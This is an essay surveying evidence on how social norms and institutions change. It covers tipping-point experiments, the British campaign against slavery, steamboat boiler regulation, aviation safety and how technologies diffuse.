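In the first crowd, *F*(0) is 1, *F*(1) is 2, and so on up to 100. In the second, *F*(1) is still 1, so the count stops there. The two crowds would look almost the same in a survey, since the average threshold is 49.50 in one and 49.51 in the other. Opinion polls are therefore a poor guide to whether a norm is about to collapse, and a reformer's results can bear little relation to the skill or effort behind them.

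A *tipping point* is the share of people who must change before most of the rest follow. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) looked for one in small online societies. The researchers divided 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people met a randomly chosen partner, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name, even when it didn't match their partner's.

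In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, most members switched to it. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate was enough to make the new name spread.

Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people remember roughly their last 12 encounters and use whichever name worked best in them. If 15 percent of the group uses the new name, a person has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of meeting it in at least seven of 12 encounters. At 25 percent, the chance is about 1 in 70. Occasionally someone meets enough users of the new name to switch, which makes it slightly more common for everyone else. These converts soon switch back when the minority is small, but if it is large enough, they convert others first.

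Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 percent threshold is not universal, and other writers had proposed figures from 10 to 40 percent. Participants in the experiment didn't care what the face was called, as long as their names for it matched. Much the same was true of which side of the road Swedes drove on. But countries deciding whether to give up a weapon care about more than matching each other, so a quarter of them could disarm without the rest following.

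A determined minority can also push a norm in a bad direction. Centola and colleagues mention research on people whom the Chinese government pays to praise the nation anonymously on social media and distract others from their grievances. If they are numerous and persistent enough, others may think most people share their view.

### When everyone would prefer to change

In Centola's groups neither name was better than the other, but James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) studied groups in which one option became better over time. Participants chose repeatedly between two options and paid a penalty for choosing differently from the others. At first most were better off with the first option, but their preferences gradually shifted until the second would have been better for the group. Many groups still stuck with the first option.

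A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would escape a harmful norm in 96 percent of cases. When participants chose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high and trapped themselves in the norm. Groups did much better when the researchers helped everyone understand that the change would benefit them. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* explains that groups get stuck because the first people to change often lose out, even when everyone shares the reasons for changing.

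People sometimes underestimate how many others agree with them. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where women traditionally needed the approval of a husband or father to work. About 87 percent of the men privately thought that women should be free to work outside the home, but roughly three-quarters underestimated how many of the others in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Of those men, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Three to five months later, 16 percent of their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent in the other group. There was no clear difference yet in how many had found one.

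This is an unusually good result for such a cheap intervention. The men already held the view, so nobody had to persuade them of it. The intervention also changed what they did, which many of the persuasion experiments did not measure. But it works only where the truth is more encouraging than people suppose. *Why should I when no one else does?* reviews experiments that told people, accurately or not, that a minority was already behaving well. In one of them, people who read that 35 percent of others were cutting down on red meat were less willing to do so themselves than people who read nothing. A similar message about flu shots had no effect.

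An institution can also change what people think others believe. In 2015 the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed 1,063 Americans five times, before and after the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. After the decision, people thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, though their own attitudes had not changed. In an earlier experiment, they told some people that such a ruling was likely, and this changed both perceived norms and personal attitudes. The survey is probably closer to what happens when a court actually rules, but it had no control group because everyone in it lived through the same decision.

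If people act partly on what they think others will accept, a law can change their behavior before it changes their own views. For the same reason, a sudden public consensus doesn't prove that people privately agree, and they may abandon the new norm just as quickly if they come to think that others have.

### Public support for a nuclear strike

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and many scholars attribute this partly to a taboo, a norm so strong that people reject the weapons without weighing costs and benefits. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) tested whether Americans held this taboo. They described al-Qaeda building nuclear weapons at a remote site in Syria, and asked people to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike that would kill about the same number of civilians. They varied each strike's chance of success.

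When a nuclear strike and a conventional strike each had a 90 percent chance of destroying the site, only about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent, about half did. Most people therefore had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but many would support using them for a large enough military advantage, so the aversion looks more like a preference than a taboo.

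A later survey by Sagan and Valentino (2017) posed a choice with far graver moral consequences. In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, and the president could either continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or force a surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, killing 100,000 civilians. Somewhat more than half of Americans preferred the bomb. When the number of civilian deaths rose to two million, nearly half still did, and about 60 percent said they would approve if the president had ordered it.

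The respondents were reading a few paragraphs on a screen, with no responsibility for the outcome and no time to think about retaliation. They might have judged differently in a real crisis, and the scenarios were built to make the nuclear option attractive. Still, their answers do show that a president who wanted to use the bomb could not count on the public to object. So if a norm has helped to prevent nuclear war, it probably worked more through leaders, officers and diplomats than through public opinion, and surveys of the public are a poor test of it.

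### Leaders who face rivals

Experiments on heads of government are almost impossible, because there are too few leaders and none would let a researcher randomly assign their nuclear policy. Results from ordinary people are an uncertain guide to how leaders would respond. Velez and colleagues chose to study basic income because few Americans had firm views on it, and they note that the most politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade. Leaders are about as politically engaged as anyone can be, and they have advisers whose job is to give them the opposing arguments.

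The bigger difference is in the incentives. A voter in Miami who became more tolerant lost nothing if her neighbor did not. A leader who gives up a weapon while a rival keeps it may lose a great deal. Suppose a leader wants only safety and has no wish to exploit anyone. Continuing an arms race is worth 0 to her. If both sides stop she gains *B*, and if she stops alone she loses *L*. She should stop only if her confidence *p* that the rival will stop too satisfies

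*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*).

If a decision-maker would lose nine times as much by stopping alone as she would gain from joint restraint, she has to be more than 90 percent sure that her rival will stop too before it makes sense for her to stop. Even a very successful campaign that doubled the value she places on joint restraint would lower that threshold only to about 82 percent. If she is 70 percent sure, she will carry on as before, even if her change of attitude is sincere.

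An inspection system that exposed a cheating rival before he got far ahead, and so halved her loss, would lower the requirement by the same amount. It would also give her more reason to be confident, because a rival who expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. In this setting, a modest change in an institution can do more than a large change in attitude, although a leader who cared nothing about joint restraint would never agree to inspections.

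The experiment in Riyadh suggests that rival governments may each be more willing to hold back than the other believes. If so, correcting that mistake could do more than trying to persuade them. But the men in Riyadh had little reason to mislead the researchers about their views, whereas a government that plans to cheat has a strong reason to say it wants restraint. Its rival will therefore want evidence that is hard to fake.

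## A historical case: the abolition of the British slave trade and slavery

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved Africans taken across the Atlantic. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, although Britain's rivals continued it, and in 1833 voted to free the slaves in most of the empire. For decades afterwards, Britain pressed other countries to end their slave trades. This is probably the most cited example of people deliberately changing both moral attitudes and institutions. It is also surprising, because a country usually expects to lose out if it gives up something valuable while its rivals keep it.

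### Quakers, petitions and sugar

People had disapproved of slavery for centuries without trying to end it. Roman legal writers thought it contrary to nature, but Roman courts enforced it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown said that critics before the eighteenth century attacked particular practices, such as the Spanish enslavement of Native Americans, but that no movement set out to abolish slavery itself.

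The Quakers, a Protestant group with no priesthood, were the first community to question slavery consistently. Many of them owned slaves. From the 1680s a minority argued that owning slaves conflicted with their pacifism and their commitment to simple living. Because any Quaker could speak at a meeting, nobody had the authority to silence them. By the 1770s American Quakers were expelling members who would not give up their slaves. Brown points out that this began in Pennsylvania and nearby colonies, where slaves were usually 5 to 10 percent of the population. Some Quakers also objected to slavery in Barbados, where the whole economy depended on it, but their dissent never gained wide support.

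Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia Quaker, took the argument against slavery to non-Quakers, sending pamphlets throughout the colonies and England. In 1787 a group in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Quakers supplied much of the money, but the best-known leaders were Anglicans, who seemed less threatening to the ruling class. Thomas Clarkson toured the country organizing support, and William Wilberforce led the cause in Parliament. The campaigners attacked the trade rather than slavery itself because they expected slavery to decline once planters could not buy new captives.

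Few Britons could vote, but anyone could sign a petition. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) counts 102 petitions in 1788, with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791 and 1792 there were 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the country's adult men. Campaigners also circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. According to New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007), around 300,000 people gave up sugar, the main product of slave labor, and sales fell by a third.

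### Why Parliament acted when it did

Despite this support, Parliament took many years to pass a law. The House of Commons rejected abolition in 1791 and voted for it in 1792, but the House of Lords set the bill aside. The French Revolution then made conservatives afraid of any reform. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*, an abolition bill failed in 1805 for the eleventh time in 15 years. Less than two years later, the Commons passed one by 283 votes to 16.

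The government had changed in those two years, though public opinion hardly had. The prime minister, William Pitt, died in January 1806, and his successors included several politicians who had long favored abolition. The British victory at Trafalgar had made the country safer. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, so abolition no longer looked like a French idea. Kaufmann and Pape find that only about thirty members of the Commons were firmly committed to the cause, and that it won because larger factions wanted to share in its popularity. They call this kind of alliance a "saintly logroll", in which the larger party accepts the burdens of the moral program and gains some legitimacy, but can't count on the moral minority's votes for anything else.

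The ban did not improve the lives of people already in slavery, although the abolitionists had hoped it would, and in 1823 they began a second campaign, this time to free those people. An unrelated political change again helped the abolitionists. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote to many middle-class men, and Protestants outside the Church of England, who were the core of the movement, became about 21 percent of the electorate. Between 140 and 200 of the candidates who won seats that year had pledged to support emancipation. In May 1833 the movement sent Parliament 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain.

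The resulting act freed more than 800,000 people, but on terms that favored their owners. The government paid slave-owners £20 million, three-quarters of it borrowed through a syndicate of London financiers (Anson and Bennett 2022, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*). The freed people got no money and had to work unpaid for their former masters for up to six more years as "apprentices". Most abolitionists opposed the compensation, but Parliament was full of property owners who did not want to set a precedent for confiscation. After another round of petitions, the government ended apprenticeship early, in 1838. The act also left out some territories, including India (Full Fact, *This is what we know about the government loan*).

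### Enforcement abroad and its cost

British abolitionists had expected other countries to follow their example. Most of the trading nations agreed in principle, but few would let the Royal Navy search their ships, so slave traders flew whichever flag still protected them. Between 1811 and 1850, slave traders shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic.

Britain responded with treaties, bribes and force. Martinez's *Slave Trade on Trial* stresses the treaties, which international and national courts enforced. The navy had fewer than ten ships off West Africa before 1835 and about thirty by the late 1840s. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships, after which Brazil began to enforce its own ban. Cuba banned slave imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with eliminating about 80 percent of the trade.

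They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the whole effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year for sixty years. Government spending was a small part of this: 0.05 percent of national income for patrols, diplomacy and courts, and 0.09 percent for compensation to slave-owners. Most of the rest is income that Britons could have earned if the slave trade and slavery had continued: 0.55 percent from the trade and supplies for it, 0.54 percent from exports to the West Indies and 0.23 percent from shipping sugar. Higher sugar prices cost consumers another 0.24 percent. The items in their table add up to 1.95 percent, and the 1.78 percent total seems to leave out 0.17 percent for lost exports to West Africa, perhaps to avoid counting them twice.

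The estimate of lost income depends on how far the British slave economy would have grown, which nobody can observe. The 0.14 percent of national income that the government spent is much more certain, and is less than the 0.33 percent that rich countries gave in development aid between 1975 and 1996. But people at the time knew that abolition was expensive. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Officials expected the compensation to require a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years.

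Some members of Parliament tried to withdraw the patrols. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes Gwee and Tan's analysis of how members voted, which found that those who supported keeping the patrols did so mainly because they opposed slavery on principle. This is evidence against the suspicion, common in France and America at the time, that the patrols were a cover for British control of the seas.

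### Did slavery stop paying?

Eric Williams gave the most famous economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped to finance the Industrial Revolution, and that British capitalists later turned against slavery because the West Indian colonies were in decline and free trade suited British capitalists better. If he was right, reformers can learn little from the case, because Britain gave up slavery only when it no longer needed it.

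In the 1970s the historian Seymour Drescher and others used trade figures to test the claim that abolition was a response to economic decline. Drescher called his book *Econocide* because he thought Britain had destroyed a thriving part of its own economy. In 1805 world sugar production reached a record, and British colonies supplied 55 percent of it. In the 35 years after Britain banned the slave trade, production in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Most historians now reject that claim. Brown says he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped making money.

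Williams's point about free-market ideas has held up better, but free trade and abolition often conflicted. Slaves grew much of the foreign sugar crop, so in 1841 abolitionists helped bring down a government that wanted to stop taxing foreign sugar more heavily than British sugar. Parliament equalized the taxes in 1846, and demand for slaves rose sharply in Brazil and Cuba. Economics may still explain part of abolition, and Brown thinks historians should reexamine why abolition and industrialization happened in the same country at the same time.

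### From disapproval to action

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown says earlier historians assumed that people would act once they saw that slavery was wrong. He thinks this seldom happens. By the 1780s antislavery feeling was widespread in Britain, but most people who held it did nothing. Brown compares them to himself, since he thinks eating meat is indefensible but eats a lot of it. In his view, historians need to explain why some people began to act.

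His answer starts with the American Revolution. When the colonists demanded their natural rights, British writers called them hypocrites for owning slaves. The colonists replied that British merchants had brought the slaves there. Neither side intended to free anyone, but by blaming each other they led people to see slavery as a choice rather than a fact of life, and opposition to it as a sign of virtue. After Britain lost the war, part of its elite began to wonder what was wrong with the empire, and the abolitionists pointed to slavery.

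Hardly any abolitionists cared about slavery alone. Clarkson wanted to make a name for himself, and Quakers wanted to restore their sense of who they were. Kaufmann and Pape emphasize that many Protestants feared God would punish England for its sins. They conclude that people make large sacrifices for foreigners mainly when the cause is part of a campaign to reform their own society. These motives make the abolitionists' success easier to explain, because it did not depend on rare selflessness.

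Enslaved people had always resisted, by running away and by revolt. In 1791 they rose in Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas, and founded Haiti there in 1804. Their revolution ended slavery there, but its effect on British politics was more mixed. France abolished slavery during the revolt, which made abolition seem more radical to British conservatives. A revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped the British campaign. Planters' militias killed hundreds of black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which disgusted the British public shortly before the election of 1832. However, a revolt in Cuba in 1844 led to harsh repression and a law against searching plantations for illegally imported slaves.

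### How easily could it have gone otherwise?

The philosopher William MacAskill used abolition in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that moral values are contingent, meaning they could easily have turned out differently. He judges a change by its significance, how long it lasts, and whether it would have happened anyway. He observes that slaves had resisted in many societies, but Britain was the only one where a campaign succeeded among people who benefited from slavery. He gives much of the credit to a small group of Quakers, especially Benjamin Lay, who confronted slave-owners with theatrical protests decades before most Quakers agreed with him. MacAskill hopes that similar "moral entrepreneurs" can improve today's values before they become fixed.

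Schliesser (2022), in the Crooked Timber post *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that this account leaves out revolution, war, politicians and the buying-off of slave-owners. The book singles out Lay but never mentions Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti. MacAskill says that a full account would cover resistance by the enslaved, but argues that if slaves resisted everywhere, resistance alone can't explain why Britain was different. But that is a reason to ask what made resistance effective in some places, and Schliesser is right that persuasion did not end slavery on its own, since abolition in 1833 also took a new electorate and £20 million paid to slave-owners.

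The historian Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, is gentler. He says that almost all scholars of abolition now agree with MacAskill that it was not inevitable, but MacAskill stresses the activists' choices, while Brown stresses the unusual moment in which they made them. Wyman-McCarthy also notes that MacAskill is more interested in why the movement arose than in how it won, and suggests that the second question might teach us more about tactics. This matters to anyone who hopes to repeat the abolitionists' success, because slavery had committed opponents long before 1787, and another Lay would probably achieve little in a country where no powerful group had a use for his cause.

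Plant (2023) challenges MacAskill's conclusion more strongly in a review of his book, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. Plant doubts that slavery would have survived indefinitely without the early abolitionists, since many people came up with similar ideas about women's rights, gay rights and animal rights at around the same time. He suspects that individual reformers change the date of such advances by decades. But Brown thinks the campaign for women's rights grew directly out of the one against slavery. If so, the two are not independent, which weakens Plant's comparison. Denmark's decision to end its slave trade was not fully independent either. It came before Britain's, but partly because Danish ministers expected Britain and France to abolish their trades soon. Even a few decades matter a great deal, because at the average rate between 1811 and 1850, each extra decade of the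 trade meant another half a million people in slavery.

MacAskill relies heavily on Brown, who is more guarded. In the Asterisk interview, Brown says that today's worldwide consensus against slavery was not inevitable, and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. But he adds, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent". He thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. He says there is no way to know what would have happened otherwise.

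He went further with 80,000 Hours, calling the changes of the nineteenth century "actually very unlikely", though he began by saying that nobody can prove or disprove such a claim. His statements in the two interviews are hard to reconcile completely, but in both he rejects the idea that economic or cultural progress would have ended slavery by itself. He told 80,000 Hours that the least likely step was for a movement to begin. Once it existed, it could keep trying until the politics were favorable, so some kind of victory became much more probable.

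### Abolition and the five links

The case is good evidence that outcomes depend on institutions as well as technology. Planters in Cuba and Brazil grew sugar, as planters in Jamaica did, but went on using slaves for half a century after Britain freed its own. The case also shows that a country can sometimes hold back while its competitors do not, and still prosper. British colonies' share of the world's sugar fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent in 1850, but West Indian sugar had been worth only about 4 percent of Britain's national income, and the country was growing rich from industry. Giving up a technology that the whole economy depended on would be much harder.

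Attitudes and institutions changed, and people changed the laws on purpose, though they needed luck with the timing. The case is weakest as a precedent for fast change. The campaign took 20 years to end the British trade, 51 to end slavery and apprenticeship in the colonies, and 80 to close the last large market for slaves across the Atlantic. That would be too slow for a technology that could do irreversible harm within a few years.

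The abolitionists also wrongly predicted that ending the trade would make planters treat their slaves better, that other countries would soon follow, and that free workers would grow sugar more cheaply than slaves. Later in the nineteenth century, European governments used the fight against slavery as an excuse for colonizing Africa. Abolition was still an enormous improvement, partly because the campaigners could see when a law had failed and go back to Parliament for another. Slavery was an ancient practice, and they could document and draw the suffering of its living victims. People trying to prevent the first disaster from a new technology can't do this because there are no victims yet.

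They may also lack the backing of a dominant power, which the abolitionists had in Britain and its navy. Haiti abolished slavery without Britain's example or force, and Kaufmann and Pape attribute French emancipation in 1848 to that year's revolution in France, so Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain is too strong. But Britain did most of the work of ending the trade. It could coerce Portugal and Brazil because they were much weaker, though nobody could have forced Britain itself to stop. When the United States objected to searches of ships flying the American flag, Britain backed down, and the United States agreed to searches only in 1862.

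This case disproves the claim that states never make large sacrifices for moral reasons, but it can't show how often they do, or which of the many causes were necessary. Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, so it isn't typical. They warn that it cannot show how widely their theory applies. They suggest studying other candidates, such as Norway's foreign aid, along with cases in which governments considered a moral act that required sacrifice and decided against it, such as the Allies' failure to bomb Auschwitz.

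## Historical cases: institutions built to make a new technology safer or more useful

The British abolitionists wanted their country to give up something profitable. More often, reformers accept a new technology and try to build institutions that make it less dangerous or spread its benefits more widely. This is usually easier, because the owners keep the technology and may gain from the change.

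### Steamboats and two safety laws

Steamboats transformed travel on the Mississippi and the Ohio, but their boilers often blew up. By one estimate, explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Nobody was sure of the cause, but one popular theory was that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers burst test boilers in a quarry outside the city. They disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. In 1836 they sent Congress a draft law with detailed technical standards.

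Congress did not act until 1838, after an explosion near Cincinnati killed 151 people, and its law left out nearly all the standards. The legal scholar Mashaw (2008) explains why the law failed. A boat's owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector $5 for checking the hull and $5 for the boilers. An inspector who turned boats away would lose business, and the owner of a boat that passed through several districts could choose the most lenient district. The law required inspectors only to make sure that boilers were "fit for use". Otherwise Congress relied on punishing captains and engineers, who could be charged with manslaughter if their negligence killed someone. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and the authorities then reduced or canceled six of the nine penalties.

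A second law, in 1852, gave the inspectors a fixed salary and sent the owners' fees to the Treasury. The inspectors now tested each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed pilots and engineers, and could revoke the licenses. A board of nine supervising inspectors wrote further rules as problems came up. After boats collided in fog, for example, the Cincinnati inspectors suspended their pilots in March 1853 for not sounding their bells and whistles every two minutes, which the board's new rules required.

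Official figures showed 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. This comparison overstates the law's effect because the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s were reporting nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) provides better evidence by combining corrected lists of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far people traveled. Explosions per million person-miles averaged about 0.044 in the late 1820s and 0.009 from 1847 to 1851, so the risk had fallen by some 80 percent before the stronger law. Mechanics had gradually improved the boilers. One of their best inventions was the "doctor pump", which kept water flowing into the boilers while a boat was at the dock, where most explosions happened.

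Langlois and his co-authors found no effect from the 1838 law and a large one from the 1852 law. They projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the second law. Multiplying their projected rates by the distances traveled gives about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the actual 47. The projected rate was still falling by about 12 percent a year and at that pace would have reached the actual 1853 level in about 1864, so on these figures the law achieved roughly a decade of progress almost at once.

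When the researchers pretended that the law had passed in 1848 or 1850, they found no effect, which makes it more likely that the law itself mattered. But doctor pumps and better water gauges were also spreading around 1850, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report summarizing the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues suspect that the research may have saved more lives than the inspections did. Both were deliberate government efforts. Deaths per million person-miles averaged 0.105 from 1847 to 1851, fell to 0.019 in the five years after the law took effect, and rose to 0.042 from 1858 to 1860.

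Many owners who had opposed the law came to support it. According to the inspectors, insurers were more willing to cover boats that had passed inspection, and owners of exempt boats began asking to be inspected. The system also had drawbacks and gaps. Mark Twain, a former pilot, wrote that a new pilot needed the signatures of two licensed pilots, which let the pilots' association keep newcomers out. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, carrying several times its legal limit of passengers, exploded near Memphis and killed more than a thousand people. Most of the passengers were Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons.

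The law also came very late. France had adopted more sophisticated boiler rules in 1823, and Americans knew about them. Mashaw points out that Congress waited 16 years after the Franklin Institute had shown what to do. Legislators traveled by steamboat too, and explosions killed three congressmen and a senator between 1831 and 1838. The delay is therefore hard to blame on distance between legislators and the people getting hurt, which Ogburn thought partly explained the slow reform of factory law.

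### How one air crash changes the rules everywhere

In December 1944, 52 countries signed the Chicago Convention, which set up what is now the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency that writes standards for international aviation, including pilot licenses, runways and maintenance. Each member must follow the standards or tell the others where its own rules differ. The agency can't punish a country that falls short, but other countries can refuse to let that country's airlines land.

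The country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the plane can take part. Under international rules, investigators look for causes to prevent another accident, and leave blame to the courts. If they find a flaw in the design, the regulator in the country that designed the plane orders a repair, and other regulators usually apply the order to every plane of that type. If the problem is a procedure, the International Civil Aviation Organization can change its standards.

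In March 1977, a Dutch and an American jumbo jet collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The Dutch captain had begun his takeoff without permission, after his crew and the controller misunderstood each other. Pilots and controllers around the world now say "takeoff" only when a controller is giving or canceling permission to take off, and "departure" at other times. Airlines also began training junior crew members to challenge a captain who seems to be making a mistake.

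Investigators can learn from accidents that almost happened if someone reports them. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, because the crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there six weeks before and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976 the United States started a confidential reporting system. Pilots report to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

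Suppose a mistake has a 1 percent chance of causing a deadly crash each time someone makes it. On average, people will make it 99 times before the first crash. Even if they report only one in ten of those mistakes, investigators will have about ten warnings before the crash.

The aviation safety system can still fail. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led the plane's software to push its nose down repeatedly. American regulators told pilots how to respond, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators around the world grounded the plane only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157 people.

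### Better institutions or better aircraft?

MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that about one air passenger died for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. MIT News' *Study* (2024) reports that the risk has roughly halved every decade and that the improvement has not slowed.

No one can tell from the trend alone how much institutions contributed, because planes also improved. Barnett credits technology, training and the work of regulators and investigators, but he has not tried to measure the share of each. Comparing countries helps, since airlines everywhere buy planes from the same few manufacturers. In 2018–2022, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best, a gap nearly as large as the 39-fold improvement in the world average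 since the 1970s. Differences in oversight, training and maintenance probably explain much of the gap, but not all of it, because airlines in poor countries also tend to fly older planes and use worse-equipped airports.

Changes within countries are more informative. *Moving Up* (Barnett, 2013), an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, examined a group of fast-developing countries that included Brazil, China and South Korea. From 2000 to 2007, a passenger on one of their flights had a 1 in 2 million chance of dying, about seven times the risk in the richest countries. Barnett had wondered whether culture was to blame, since a co-pilot in a deferential society might be reluctant to contradict the captain. But in the period from 2008 to 2012, the risk was down to 1 in 6.6 million, and the remaining gap with the richest countries was small enough to be due to chance. The least developed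 countries did not improve.

The clearest example is South Korea, whose airlines had several deadly crashes in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2001 the United States downgraded the country's safety rating, which stopped its airlines from adding American routes. The government tightened its oversight and regained the rating within months. Korean airlines had no passenger deaths from 2008 to 2012. National culture can hardly have changed so much in a decade, so rules and training seem to have overcome a supposed problem of attitudes.

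Even this evidence doesn't completely separate the effects of institutions from those of aircraft. MIT News' *Study* (2020) highlights sharp improvements in China and Eastern Europe, but airlines in both were replacing Soviet-designed planes with Western ones. The planes in fatal crashes in Barnett's developing countries were also smaller than average, carrying 62 people compared with 115 on the typical flight. And institutions caused many of the improvements in aircraft. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems partly because Congress required them after two planes collided over a Los Angeles suburb in 1986. In such cases, it makes little sense to ask how much safety came from the equipment and how much from the law.

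### Which countries gain most from an invention

Institutions can also affect how much a country gains from a technology. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) argues that countries overtake others during an industrial revolution by spreading *general-purpose technologies* most widely. The more common explanation is that they dominate new, fast-growing industries and collect monopoly profits. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. Spreading them takes many competent engineers, so the institutions that matter most are the ones that teach ordinary engineering skills to many people.

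Ding tested the two theories against three industrial revolutions. If dominating new industries matters most, a country should pull ahead soon after the breakthrough, because it was first, and its growth should be concentrated in a few industries. If diffusion matters most, the gains should arrive decades later, go to the country that adopts the technology most widely, and appear across the economy.

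Ding said in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that in the first industrial revolution, the gradual spread of iron machinery through the whole economy did more than Britain's dominance in cotton textiles to put it ahead of France and the Netherlands. Mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, helped supply the skills. In the second industrial revolution, Germany had the best chemists, but productivity grew faster in the United States, which spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.

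The third case is the best test because the theories predict opposite results. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and in making key computer components, so it should have overtaken the United States if new industries were decisive. But American companies in other industries adopted computers faster than Japanese ones, helped by universities that had expanded computer science, and Japan's productivity stopped catching up in the 1990s. Ding concluded that foreign threats and different types of capitalism explained less of the results. His later book adds a statistical comparison of computer use across many more countries.

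The scholars discussing Ding's book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mostly accepted that earlier writers had paid too much attention to new industries. Daniel Drezner mainly objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers have begun to identify them early from patents, by counting how many different fields mention a technology. That may help, but with only three revolutions to study, researchers could easily choose the technology that fits the outcome. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen have a similar worry about the institutions, and want Ding to specify beforehand what a good training system looks like so that he isn't inferring its quality from the success that followed.

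David Kang thinks Japan's case has a simpler explanation, which is that it had far fewer people than the United States and its governments put off economic reform. Ding answers that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, so Japan was a real challenger. Japan's smaller population can explain why it would have struggled to build a bigger economy than America's, but not why its productivity stalled. Slow reform might explain the stall, and it could also be one reason computers spread slowly in Japan.

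If Ding is right, his cases are good evidence that outcomes depend on institutions as well as inventions, but weaker evidence that people can create the right institutions on purpose. Drezner complains that the theory leaves out politics, and Ding admits that he doesn't fully explain why some countries trained more engineers than others. He suggests that decentralized education systems may respond faster to new demands. He also sees a political obstacle, because many people each gain a little when skills spread, while a favored industry gains a lot from help and will lobby for it. Spreading skills makes electricity more useful, but with a technology like Bostrom's easy bomb it would increase the number of people able to cause a disaster.

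### When people can learn from accidents

Steamboats and airliners had several advantages that other technologies may lack. One was that their failures were easy to see. Steamboat boilers usually burst at or near a dock, often in front of a crowd, and a single explosion put more pressure on Congress than any table of annual deaths. Asbestos killed people decades after they breathed it in, so there was no single disaster to prompt action.

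Most of the people killed in airline accidents were customers. Passengers who don't trust an airline can stay at home, which gives airlines a reason to accept strict rules. Airlines have less reason to worry about harm to people who aren't their customers. MIT News reports an estimate by Barnett and Reig Torra that people catching Covid-19 on planes led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. Most of those who died had caught it from passengers after the flight. From 2018 to 2022, accidents killed 153 passengers in the two safer groups of countries. The usual safety statistics don't include the pandemic deaths.

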